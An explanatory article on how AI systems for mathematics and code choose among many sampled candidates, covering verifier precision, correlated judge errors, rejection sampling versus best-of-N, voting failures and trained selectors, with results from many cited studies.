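# How AI systems choose among many candidate proofs and hypotheses

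## The selection problem and its terms

Language models pick their words partly at random, so repeated runs on the same problem produce different attempts. AI systems for mathematics, programming and science use this to produce dozens, thousands or even millions of attempts at one problem, then return one or a few of them. The selection problem is how to decide which attempts to return.

Suppose a system has produced 100 attempted proofs of one mathematical statement, and perhaps two are correct. The other 98 contain errors, some obvious and some hidden in a single line. The correct proofs are not labeled, and a mathematician might need weeks to read all 100 carefully. The selection problem is how the system can return a correct one.

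Picking at random succeeds one time in fifty. Doing better requires a way to tell the proofs apart. Researchers call the model or system that writes the proofs the *generator* and each proof a *candidate*, a word that also covers answers, programs and hypotheses. A *selector* is anything that accepts, rejects or ranks candidates, whether a rule, a model, an experiment or a person. A *verifier* is a selector that judges whether a candidate is correct.

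Suppose the system's verifier accepts the two correct proofs and, by mistake, five of the 98 wrong ones. The system then returns one of the seven accepted proofs at random.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (pass@k) | Chance that at least one of k candidates is correct | 100% for the whole pool; 19% for ten proofs drawn from it |
| Selected accuracy | Chance that the candidate finally returned is correct | 2 in 7, about 29% |
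| False-positive rate | Share of wrong candidates that the selector accepts | 5 of 98, about 5% |
| Precision | Share of accepted candidates that are correct | 2 of 7, about 29% |

Selected accuracy equals precision here only because the system picks at random from the accepted proofs; a system that also ranked them could do better or worse. Most of the proofs this verifier accepts are wrong, even though its false-positive rate is only 5%, because wrong proofs outnumber right ones by 49 to 1. Not all papers use these terms the same way. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong. By that definition, the verifier above has a false-positive rate of 71%.

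### Coverage and selected accuracy

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates coverage from a pool of N candidates, c of them correct, as 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k candidates from N. The fraction is the chance that k candidates drawn from the pool include no correct ones. If two of 100 proofs are correct, coverage is 19% for k = 10, 75% for k = 50 and 100% for k = 100.

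Selected accuracy does not rise as the pool grows. Whether the verifier checks ten of the proofs or all of them, any proof it accepts has the same two-in-seven chance of being correct, because the number of correct proofs and the number of wrong proofs that pass grow in the same proportion.

Brown and colleagues found much the same with real selectors. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempt 128 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried three ways of choosing an answer: the most common one, the one rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score responses), and a vote weighted by those ratings. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from choosing correctly on 40.50% of problems to 41.41%. Voting gains little because a right answer that appears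 once in a thousand attempts does not change which answer is most common.

The right solutions probably differed from the wrong ones in ways a better selector could have detected. When the same team read 105 solutions that reached correct answers to easier problems, they found that over 90% used valid steps, even on problems the model seldom solved.

These problems have become easy for newer models. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) reports 98.60% accuracy at the first attempt for Gemma 4 31B on 500 MATH problems, which leaves a selector almost no room to improve the result. The gap between coverage and selected accuracy matters on problems that a generator rarely solves, and those are now harder ones. Tomihari and Ichikawa also point out that a selector must return a member of the pool, so even a perfect selector fails when the pool holds no correct candidate, and selected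 accuracy can never exceed the pool's coverage. A stronger selector can bring accuracy closer to this limit, which only new candidates can raise.

### What a criterion asks, and how fully anyone can state it

The *selection criterion* is the property that a selector is meant to pick out. People often conflate several criteria for proofs. The simplest is correctness, which means that every step follows. But a correct proof may not answer the question its author meant. If someone typed "greater than" instead of "at least", a correct proof of the typed statement doesn't prove the intended one. Even a correct proof that answers the intended question may not be worth having, because the result is already known or too minor for anyone to use.

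In programming contests, passing the tests and being correct can easily differ. Li and colleagues examined by hand 50 programs that had passed every test in their dataset, CodeContests. They found that 4% gave wrong outputs and 46% were either wrong or too slow for the problems' time limits. Tests can also reject correct programs. When Brown and colleagues ran solutions that the dataset lists as correct, they found failures on 35 of 122 problems, in part because some problems allowed several outputs but the tests accepted only one.

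Criteria also differ in how fully people can state them. Some are explicit enough for a program to apply, such as whether a formal proof in a language like Lean compiles. People can state other criteria but need judgement to apply them. A written proof is rigorous if each step follows from what came before and no gap remains, but two competent readers may disagree about whether a particular gap counts. Some criteria have never been fully stated. Mathematicians often agree on which results are deep, but no one has written a definition of depth that an outsider could apply.

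The middle condition causes much of the trouble, because a stated criterion can look more settled than it is. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) used a language model as a *model judge*, a model that scores or compares candidates, on 204 written competition proofs. With one set of instructions, it accepted nearly all the correct proofs, but its precision, the share of accepted proofs that were correct, was only 18%. With different instructions, the same model reached 58% precision on the same proofs but missed about 13% of the correct ones. Human markers are a firmer standard, though not a perfect one. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimated accuracy of 90.4% for the human labels on a larger collection of proofs.

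Criteria differ in what they require and, separately, in how fully people can state them. A machine can confirm that a formal proof establishes its formal statement, but a reader generally still has to judge whether that statement is *faithful*, meaning that it expresses what its author meant.

### Hand-specified and learned selectors

A hand-specified selector follows a rule that a person wrote, while a learned selector is a model trained to score candidates using labelled examples. Mahdavi and colleagues built one of each to mark written proofs as correct or incorrect.

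The hand-written rule marked a proof incorrect if the problem contained the word "triangle". Otherwise, it marked the proof correct if the text contained three hyphens in a row, and incorrect if it didn't. The rule agreed with the human labels 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did. The learned selector, a tiny neural network that worked from numerical summaries of each problem and proof, reached 75% agreement, more than five percentage points above Claude Sonnet 4.

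Both selectors computed a score that correlated with correctness on that test set, but neither checked the mathematics. The scores correlated with correctness because language models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which produced more correct proofs than the others in that collection, often divide their proofs with hyphens. Anyone can see this by reading the hand-written rule, but the learned selector can't be read in the same way. Without the comparison, its 75% result could have been mistaken for mathematical skill.

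### History: 2021 and 2022

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, gave the trained verifier its familiar form. The researchers trained a generator on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics word problems that they had commissioned. They then had it attempt each training problem 100 times and labelled every attempt by its final answer alone. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to estimate the chance that a solution was right. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest estimate, a procedure now called *best-of-N*. This improved accuracy about as much as using a model 30 times larger would have. The researchers noted that some solutions reached the right answer by flawed reasoning and so counted as correct in training. With their smaller model, accuracy also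 rose only up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) selected answers without a trained verifier. They sampled 40 solutions and returned the most common final answer, reasoning that correct solutions would agree more often than mistaken ones. This raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% with no further training. Wang and colleagues limit the method to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set. It can't choose among 100 proofs of one statement, because they all end in the same line. In the same year, DeepMind's AlphaCode applied a related idea to programming contests. It wrote up to a million programs per problem and ran each on the example tests in the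 problem statement, a hand-specified filter that removed about 99% of them. Thousands could still remain, so a separate model generated more inputs and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to ten in all. The hidden tests served as a *held-out check*, a test that had played no part in producing or choosing the programs. The best version solved 34.2% of the problems in the validation set, and Li and colleagues report that a large gap remained between their selection method and a perfect one.

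### Is checking easier than producing?

Cobbe and colleagues justified their method partly on the grounds that verification is "a simpler task than generation in general". This claim is common in work on selectors, and the everyday case for it is strong. Solving a sudoku means trying many possibilities, while checking a finished grid takes a minute. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the argument for deduction using a network of statements joined by inferences. Producing a proof requires finding a path from the premises to the conclusion, while checking one requires only confirming that each link in the proposed path holds.

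Complexity theory formalises the gap between checking a solution and finding one. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so *The Future of Facts* (2026) overstates the case when it bases the gap on P versus NP and calls it provable for many problems. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) provides some direct evidence of the gap from trained models, which learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once) without being able to produce them.

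NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking may well be easier than finding within NP, but that does not establish whether the same holds outside it. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) helps show when checking an answer can be harder than producing one. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can check a proposed answer by comparing the two, so producing is at least as hard as checking. If a question has many right answers, a producer needs only one and can keep to easy cases, while a checker must judge every proposal, including borderline ones. Checking can still be easy in such cases. For example, there are infinitely many odd numbers, but the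 last digit is enough to tell whether a number is odd.

Some answers are easier to check than to produce, while others are as hard or harder. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. His example from science is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition answer trivial to check, though no such key exists for an open problem. A good set of tests makes a program nearly as easy to check.

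A checker can also require a proof along with the program, or a program so simple that it obviously stops, and reject everything else. Formal proof works this way, since the generator must supply every step in a form that a machine can check. The argument applies less well to written proofs. The picture of a path through a network assumes that one can see whether each link holds. In a written proof, whether a step holds is often disputed, and one bad step invalidates the whole proof.

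In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models, most of them small or mid-sized, judge one another's answers on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As verifiers, the models recognised correct answers less often when the problem was harder, and caught errors less often when the generator was stronger. The problems had known final answers, so the results may not carry over unchanged to proofs. If they do, the opening example was optimistic in assuming that the verifier accepts both correct proofs. The generator failed in 98 of 100 attempts at that statement, so a verifier would probably reject some correct proofs of it.

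## What theory says an imperfect selector can achieve

### Precision of a pass/fail verifier

The simplest selector to analyse is a verifier that either accepts a candidate or rejects it. Let p be the chance that a single candidate is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and f its false-positive rate. A fresh draw from the generator turns out to be correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Precision is therefore

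pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

In the earlier example of 100 proofs, p was 0.02, t was 1 and f was 5/98, which gives the same two in seven.

The formula does not include the number of samples, which is why a larger pool did not raise selected accuracy in that example. If a system returns the first candidate its verifier accepts, that candidate is equally likely to be correct whether it took one sample or a million to find. Extra samples only make it more likely that the verifier accepts a candidate at all.

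| p | Verifier | Precision | Average draws per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | t = 0.9, f = 0.05 | 15% | 17 |
| 0.2 | t = 0.9, f = 0.05 | 82% | 5 |
| 0.01 | t = 0.9, f = 0.001 | 90% | 100 |
| 0.01 | two independent checks, each with t = 0.9, f = 0.05 | 77% | 95 |

The first two rows describe the same verifier. It looks dependable on problems the generator solves one time in five, but on problems the generator solves one time in a hundred, most of what it accepts is wrong. A benchmark of moderately hard problems can therefore be misleading about how well a verifier will do on very hard ones, even if t and f stay the same.

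At p = 0.01, the odds that a candidate is correct are 1 to 99, and passing the verifier multiplies those odds by t/f, which here is 18. Improving t hardly helps, because even a verifier that accepted every correct candidate would raise precision from 15% to only 17%. Reaching 90% precision requires reducing f about fiftyfold, to roughly 0.001.

### Second checks and shared errors

Checking every candidate twice might be an easier way to get a low f. If the checks are independent, passing each one multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 18, so precision rises from 15% with one check to 77% with two. A third independent check would raise it to 98%.

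Independence is a strong condition because it requires the second check to accept only 5% of the wrong candidates that passed the first. Those candidates have errors that the first checker failed to detect, and an error that is hard for one model to detect is often hard for another. If the second check accepts half of them instead of 5%, precision after both checks is about 25%, not much better than after one.

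Measurements suggest that language models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, but one Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so replacing both checkers with better ones may lower f but make the second check more redundant.

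If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Neither panel was checking proofs, so the exact figures may not apply to proof selection.

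A model that checks its own work may miss the same mistakes it failed to avoid when producing it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, some their own and some from the other five, without telling them which were which. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each generator's errors were, they found that every model's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the error was its own. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the question afresh didn't help much, because in 79% of cases it produced the same error or a compatible one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a similar pattern across model families: verifiers accepted more wrong answers the more closely their own solutions resembled the generator's, and strong reasoning models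 gained most from a verifier of a different family.

### The ceiling on resampling

A system that draws candidates until one passes a verifier is using *rejection sampling*. The method suits programming, where a set of tests can serve as the verifier and computer time is cheap. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that a weak model often can't match a strong one this way, despite hopes that it could with enough attempts. The program it returns is correct only as often as its passing programs are, and more attempts don't raise that rate. The weak model therefore falls short whenever a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than that.

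They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. The original tests acted as the verifier, and the many tests added in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, provided the held-out check. After removing tasks with inconsistent or faulty tests, the researchers had 150 tasks from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP. They gathered at least 50 programs per task from each model, and at least 200 on HumanEval+. The models ranged from small open ones such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen to Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command family and GPT-4o.

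Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often, and the relationship was close to linear across model families. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. Much of the effect came from tasks with weak tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. In one such task, the function must return only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen wrote a program that also rounded every number to an integer, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

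For a single problem, the formula gives a precision that does not depend on the number of attempts. Across a whole benchmark, though, more attempts can make the accepted programs worse. Stroebl and colleagues found that tasks fell mostly into two groups, easy and hard. The easy ones pass within an attempt or two, so later acceptances come mainly from hard tasks, where p is low and precision is therefore low too.

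Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+ show how fast this happens. The model succeeded on 87% of attempts at the easier 58% of tasks and on 13% of attempts at the rest. The original tests passed every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. With these values, 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct. The share falls to 58% for tasks that first pass on the second attempt and 42% for those that first pass on the third. Unlimited attempts would raise overall accuracy from 56% to about 72%, compared with 100% for a perfect verifier.

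Whether the later attempts are worth making depends on how harmful a wrong program is. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, nothing for returning no program, and a penalty for a wrong one that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. At low penalties, the best number was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families because their false positives rose only gradually with more attempts. The researchers could not explain why these families differed from the others.

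All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would have different ceilings. The experiments also used human-written tests that accepted every correct solution, which few real projects have. The ceiling argument requires only that f be above zero, but it applies to systems that return the first program to pass. A system that then compares the passing programs, as AlphaCode did when it grouped them by output, in effect uses a different selector with its own t and f.

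### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Many verifiers produce a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to set a threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold lowers f, but it also lowers t. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection) shows this trade-off by plotting t on the vertical axis against f on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. A threshold that accepts everything is at the top right, where both rates are 1. As the threshold rises, the point moves down and to the left, towards the origin, where the verifier accepts nothing. A verifier that scored at random would trace the diagonal, and a perfect one would have a point in the top left corner, where it accepts every correct candidate and no wrong ones.

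Here is an imaginary verifier at four thresholds, again with p = 0.01:

| Threshold | t | f | t/f | Precision | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 2 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 15% | 17 |
| Strict | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 23% | 78 |
| Very strict | 0.03 | 0.001 | 30 | 23% | 775 |

Between the last two rows the cost rises tenfold and precision doesn't move. Although f has fallen to 0.001, the value that gave 90% precision earlier, t has fallen just as far. Precision depends on the ratio t/f, which on the graph is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the chosen point. As the threshold gets stricter, the point slides towards the origin and that slope approaches the slope of the curve itself there. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that this slope sets the limit on accuracy. If the slope at the origin is s, rejection sampling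 with unlimited computation reaches

sp / (sp + 1 − p).

For this verifier the slope s is 30, which limits its accuracy to 23%. Reaching 90% at p = 0.01 would take a slope of about 890. The limit doesn't apply to a verifier that scores some correct candidates higher than any wrong one. Its curve rises vertically from the origin, and a strict enough threshold makes it perfectly accurate.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that best-of-N reaches the same limit as N grows. For finite N, rejection sampling does at least as well with the same average number of draws, provided the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. With a perfect verifier and p = 0.01, for example, rejection sampling needs 100 draws on average and always ends with a correct candidate. Best-of-100 makes 100 draws every time. In 37% of cases none of them is correct and it returns a wrong one,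 while in many others it finds a correct one early and keeps drawing. Rejection sampling stops early in those cases and can use the saved draws on runs that need more than 100. In practice, its disadvantages are that nobody knows in advance how long a run will take and that the draws are hard to make in parallel.

If the curve is concave, best-of-N also never gets worse as N rises. So if accuracy on a problem falls with more samples, its curve cannot be concave everywhere, and candidates with some higher scores must be less likely to be correct than those with slightly lower scores. This is one form of over-optimisation.

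The same analysis shows why results at small budgets are a poor guide to large ones. With a small budget the threshold must be lax, so accuracy depends on the top right of the curve, where the verifier only has to reject clearly bad candidates. With a large budget it depends on the region near the origin, where the verifier has to separate right from wrong among the candidates it scores highest. A verifier can do well at the first task and poorly at the second, or the reverse. Dorner and colleagues prove that any record of rejection sampling's accuracy up to some budget is consistent with one verifier whose accuracy ends at 0% and another whose accuracy ends at 100%. Even if the curve is assumed to be concave and accuracy is still rising, a larger budget could bring anything from no further gain to 100% accuracy. Best-of-N results are hard to extrapolate for much the same reason.

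To test the theory, the team used Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and verifiers on GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The verifiers rated each answer from 0 to 10, usually five times, and the team averaged the ratings. For a few questions, they collected 1,000 answers each, estimated the ROC curves and predicted the accuracy of both methods. In the example they describe in most detail, the predictions were within one percentage point of the measured accuracy. On another GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged.

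The pattern held on the full test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. Rejection sampling, capped at 25 draws per question, beat best-of-N at small budgets, and the gap closed at larger ones. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at small budgets but clearly different at large ones. These experiments support the mathematics more than any practical forecast, because the researchers estimated each curve from the same labelled answers they used to simulate the two methods. Someone facing an unsolved problem has no labelled answers for estimating a curve.

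### Submitting several answers

Voting also has a ceiling, which depends on how the answers are distributed. As samples accumulate, the vote settles on whichever answer the generator gives most often. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that if that answer is wrong but the generator can also produce the right one, coverage rises towards 100% while the accuracy of the vote falls towards zero. The right answer can win without a majority, because wrong answers are often split among several alternatives. In one of the paper's data sets, the right answer was the most common on 45% of problems but made up more than half of the answers on only 20%.

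*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines voting, which selects answers only by how often they come up, with best-of-N, which uses only a reward model's scores. It covers cases where a system may submit k answers and succeeds if any of them is right. The method draws N candidates, groups them by final answer, discards answers that came up too rarely, and submits the k remaining answers that the reward model scores highest.

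Rare answers are discarded because a reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about them. Suppose its mean squared error, over everything the generator produces, is 0.0001. An answer that makes up 1% of the output can then have a squared error of at most 0.01, so its score is off by no more than 0.1. But an answer that appears once in 10,000 draws could be completely wrong and still have a score of 1, because that error adds only 0.0001 to the average. The more samples best-of-N draws, the more of these rare answers it includes, and it picks the one with the most inflated score.

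The proof assumes that each problem has exactly one best answer, that the reward model's mean squared error is at most ε², and that its error on the best answer is a separate quantity, δ. The chance of failure is then at most about δ plus a constant times √(ε²/(pk)), where p is the chance that a single draw is correct and k is the number of answers submitted. Quadrupling k halves the second term. Di and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this bound in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Voting can fail on some problems even with a perfect reward model, and the worst-case bound for best-of-N gets worse as N grows.

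Like plain voting, the method needs final answers it can count, so it can't choose among proofs of the same statement. The theorem's cut-off also depends on p, which nobody knows for an unsolved problem. With p = 0.01, one submission and the error above, the guarantee requires about 22,000 candidates.

The experiments used far fewer samples, between 100 and 2,000, and the gains were modest. Qwen3-4B generated the answers, and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, scored them. With one submission on MATH-500, best-of-N scored 83.6%, voting 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority between 86% and 87.4%, depending on the cut-off. With ten submissions, all three methods scored within about half a point of 90%. The difference was clearer on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems, where best-of-N tended to get worse as the number of samples rose towards 2,000, while Best-of-Majority held roughly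 steady.

### Checking partial solutions

All the selectors described so far evaluate only finished candidates. A long proof can go wrong on its first page, which wastes everything written after that. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how much of this waste a system could avoid by checking as it writes. The paper defines a *process verifier* as one that decides whether a partial text can still be completed into a valid one.

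The simplest example is a generator that writes D symbols, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, when the only valid text is all zeros. Rejection sampling on whole texts needs 2^D attempts on average, or D × 2^D symbol draws. With a perfect process verifier, the system can check each symbol as it appears and redraw it if it is wrong, which takes two draws per symbol on average, or 2D in all. For 20 symbols, that is 40 draws instead of about 21 million.

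Botta and colleagues also prove that some tasks are intractable without such help. In one construction, the generator's behaviour on long texts hides a secret string, and any method needs about 2^(D−1) calls to the generator to find it. Another task is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks for a subset of given weights that adds up to an exact total. Anyone can check a proposed subset quickly, but finding one is NP-hard, which means a fast general method would also solve every problem in NP quickly.

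The savings depend on the verifier judging partial texts correctly, which is difficult for proofs because knowing whether an argument can still be completed may be as hard as completing it. In practice, systems use trained models to estimate whether it can, and a single mistake can commit the search to a dead end. Botta and colleagues therefore let the generator backtrack. When the verifier rejects the text, the system erases the last few tokens (the word fragments that language models write in) and rewrites them. They report better accuracy with less computation, using trained verifiers on two tasks, balancing brackets and writing test cases for Python functions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a less favourable result for two seven-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. Search guided by imperfect verifiers beat plain repeated sampling when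 there were few samples, but its advantage shrank as the number grew, and eventually it did worse.

### The rates that theory leaves open

These results depend on the values of p, t and f, which have to be measured and vary widely. The HumanEval tests accepted 25% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong programs. In the medical study by Jin and colleagues, models checking their own answers accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. At that rate, even a verifier that accepted every correct answer would improve the odds by a factor of only 1.4. A model's rates can also change. Mahdavi and colleagues changed them considerably by rewriting a judge's instructions, and Zhou and colleagues found that they shift with the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the generator.

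Verifiers with the same average error rates can also perform very differently, depending on how their errors are distributed across problems. Suppose two verifiers accept every correct candidate and an average of 5% of wrong ones, with p = 0.01 on every problem. The first accepts 5% of the wrong candidates on each problem, so rejection sampling with it returns a correct candidate 17% of the time. The second makes no errors on 19 problems out of 20 and accepts everything on the twentieth, which raises the success rate to 95%. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that one verifier's errors tend to cluster among answers to the same problem, although its analysis could not fully separate this from differences in difficulty. Voting among several verifiers would not remove this clustering, which arises within each verifier's own judgements.

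A very low f is hard to measure. For us to be 95% confident that f is below 0.001, a verifier would have to reject about 3,000 wrong candidates without a mistake, and many more if its errors cluster by problem. Someone also has to check that every candidate labeled wrong is wrong. No such labels exist for an open problem, so f has to be estimated on other problems, where the generator may make different mistakes.

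## Experiments on selecting answers and code

Researchers test selectors on problems whose answers they already know. Usually, a generator attempts each problem several times, and the researchers save these attempts as a fixed pool. They label each attempt right or wrong, and every selector chooses from the same pool without seeing the labels. The researchers then compare the accuracy of each selector's choices with that of a random pick, which equals the candidates' average accuracy, and that of a perfect selector, which equals the pool's coverage.

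When selectors share one pool of candidates, any difference in their results comes from how they choose. If each drew its own candidates, one could win because its pool happened to contain more correct ones. To hide the labels, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, removed every field that could reveal an answer from their files before any selector ran, and restored the fields only after the selector had chosen.

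This design depends on known answers, which limits what it can show. Most of these experiments check only the final answer or test results, not the reasoning behind them. Some leave out problems where every candidate is wrong, since all selectors fail on them equally. Researchers working on an open problem can't do this, because they don't know which pools contain a correct candidate. Several of the selectors below also needed labelled answers for training.

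### How the selectors choose

*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) compared several selectors on 256 non-proof problems from two American mathematics competitions. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote 64 solutions to each problem. The selectors included a majority vote over the final answers, a reward model with 72 billion parameters, and QwQ itself as a judge. QwQ judged each solution separately, several times, and ended each judgment with a yes or no.

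In the method the paper is named after, a model reads many solutions together and picks the best. Another model first summarises each solution to save space. The selecting model receives a prompt with up to 16 numbered summaries and instructions to group them by final answer, explain where they contradict one another, rule out those with errors, and finish with the number of its choice. The 64 summaries would not all fit in one prompt, so the team ran a tournament in which QwQ picked a winner from each of four groups of 16, then compared the four winners. This takes five comparisons, compared with 63 for a knockout between pairs.

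| Selector | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 60.0% | 0% |
| Reward model | 66.8% | 27% |
| Majority vote | 68.4% | 33% |
| Model judge, one solution at a time | 69.1% | 36% |
| GenSelect, one tournament | 72.1% | 48% |
| GenSelect, vote over eight tournaments | 73.4% | 53% |
| Perfect selector | 85.2% | 100% |

The last column gives each selector's improvement over a random pick as a share of the largest improvement possible. Even the best method achieved only about half of the possible improvement. One tournament beat the judge by about eight problems out of 256, although both used the same model for judging. Comparing solutions in pairs worked as well as comparing 16 together, though larger groups took less compute. The gain therefore seems to come from comparing solutions, whatever the group size.

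The reward model did worse than a plain vote, which Toshniwal and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between QwQ's solutions and those the reward model was trained on. They also tested whether the computation used to choose among solutions would be better used to generate more of them. With QwQ, a vote over 32 solutions scored 68.0%, while 16 solutions followed by 16 runs of GenSelect scored 71.9%. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, the vote scored slightly higher than GenSelect at the smallest amount of computation and lower at larger amounts.

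GenSelect prompts the model to weigh the clarity, efficiency and sophistication of the solutions that pass its checks, but the experiment scores only the final answer. The results therefore don't show whether the model chose the clearest correct solution, or which it would choose if a wrong solution were clearer than a correct one. Researchers have since applied the method to written proofs.

A system can also rank candidates by the generator's confidence, which is the probability the generator assigned to the words it wrote. This takes almost no extra computation, since the generator computes those probabilities as it writes. But the ranking can be useless, as the experiments on school word problems below show.

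### Training a small model to choose

Small models select solutions poorly when they are only prompted to do so. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to pick a correct solution from several candidates. They took 37,000 mathematics problems that the model solved less than half the time and built pools of 2 to 16 of its own solutions, with at least one but no more than half correct in each pool. An automatic checker labelled the final answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model whenever it picked a correct solution. The team trained a second copy on programming problems in the same way, using tests to label the programs.

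Each model then chose among eight new attempts by the original Qwen3-1.7B at math and programming problems. The math problems came from AIME and HMMT, the two competitions used in the earlier study, and the programming problems came from LiveCodeBench.

| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% | not applicable |
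| 1.7B model, prompted only | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| 1.7B model, trained on mathematics | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| 1.7B model, trained on code | 57.1% | 44.6% | 26.3% | 36.8% |
| 8B model, prompted only | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| Perfect selector | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

Training made the small model almost as good at choosing mathematics solutions as one nearly five times its size. The small model's lead over voting on AIME means little, because it is only about half a problem and each year's set has 30. The HMMT result is more impressive, because voting did no better than a random pick. The model trained on mathematics also chose well among solutions by a stronger generator, Qwen3-8B, scoring 56.3% on HMMT, where a perfect selector would have scored 56.7%.

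The gains on code were much smaller, and the model trained on code was barely better at choosing programs than the one trained on mathematics. The researchers partly blame mistakes in the test-based labels. They also think programs are harder to compare, because a reader has to consider unusual inputs and running time as well as the main idea.

When running the candidate programs is impractical, a model can try to predict what they would do. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) ranks programs with a separate model trained to predict their outputs on a set of tests, and reports results only slightly worse than those from running the tests.

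### When correct answers are in the minority

Voting relies on correct solutions agreeing, but some questions have many correct answers, which splits the vote. Vaidya and colleagues studied this with questions about causal graphs, diagrams that show which variables affect which others. A typical question is which set of variables to adjust for when measuring a treatment's effect, so that common causes don't distort the result. Often several sets are correct.

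Suppose 60% of a generator's answers are correct, split evenly among four different sets, and the other 40% all give the same wrong set. Each correct set gets about 15% of the votes, so the wrong one usually wins. The bound the researchers prove implies that the vote returns a correct answer at most 18% of the time with 100 samples and less than 1% of the time with 200.

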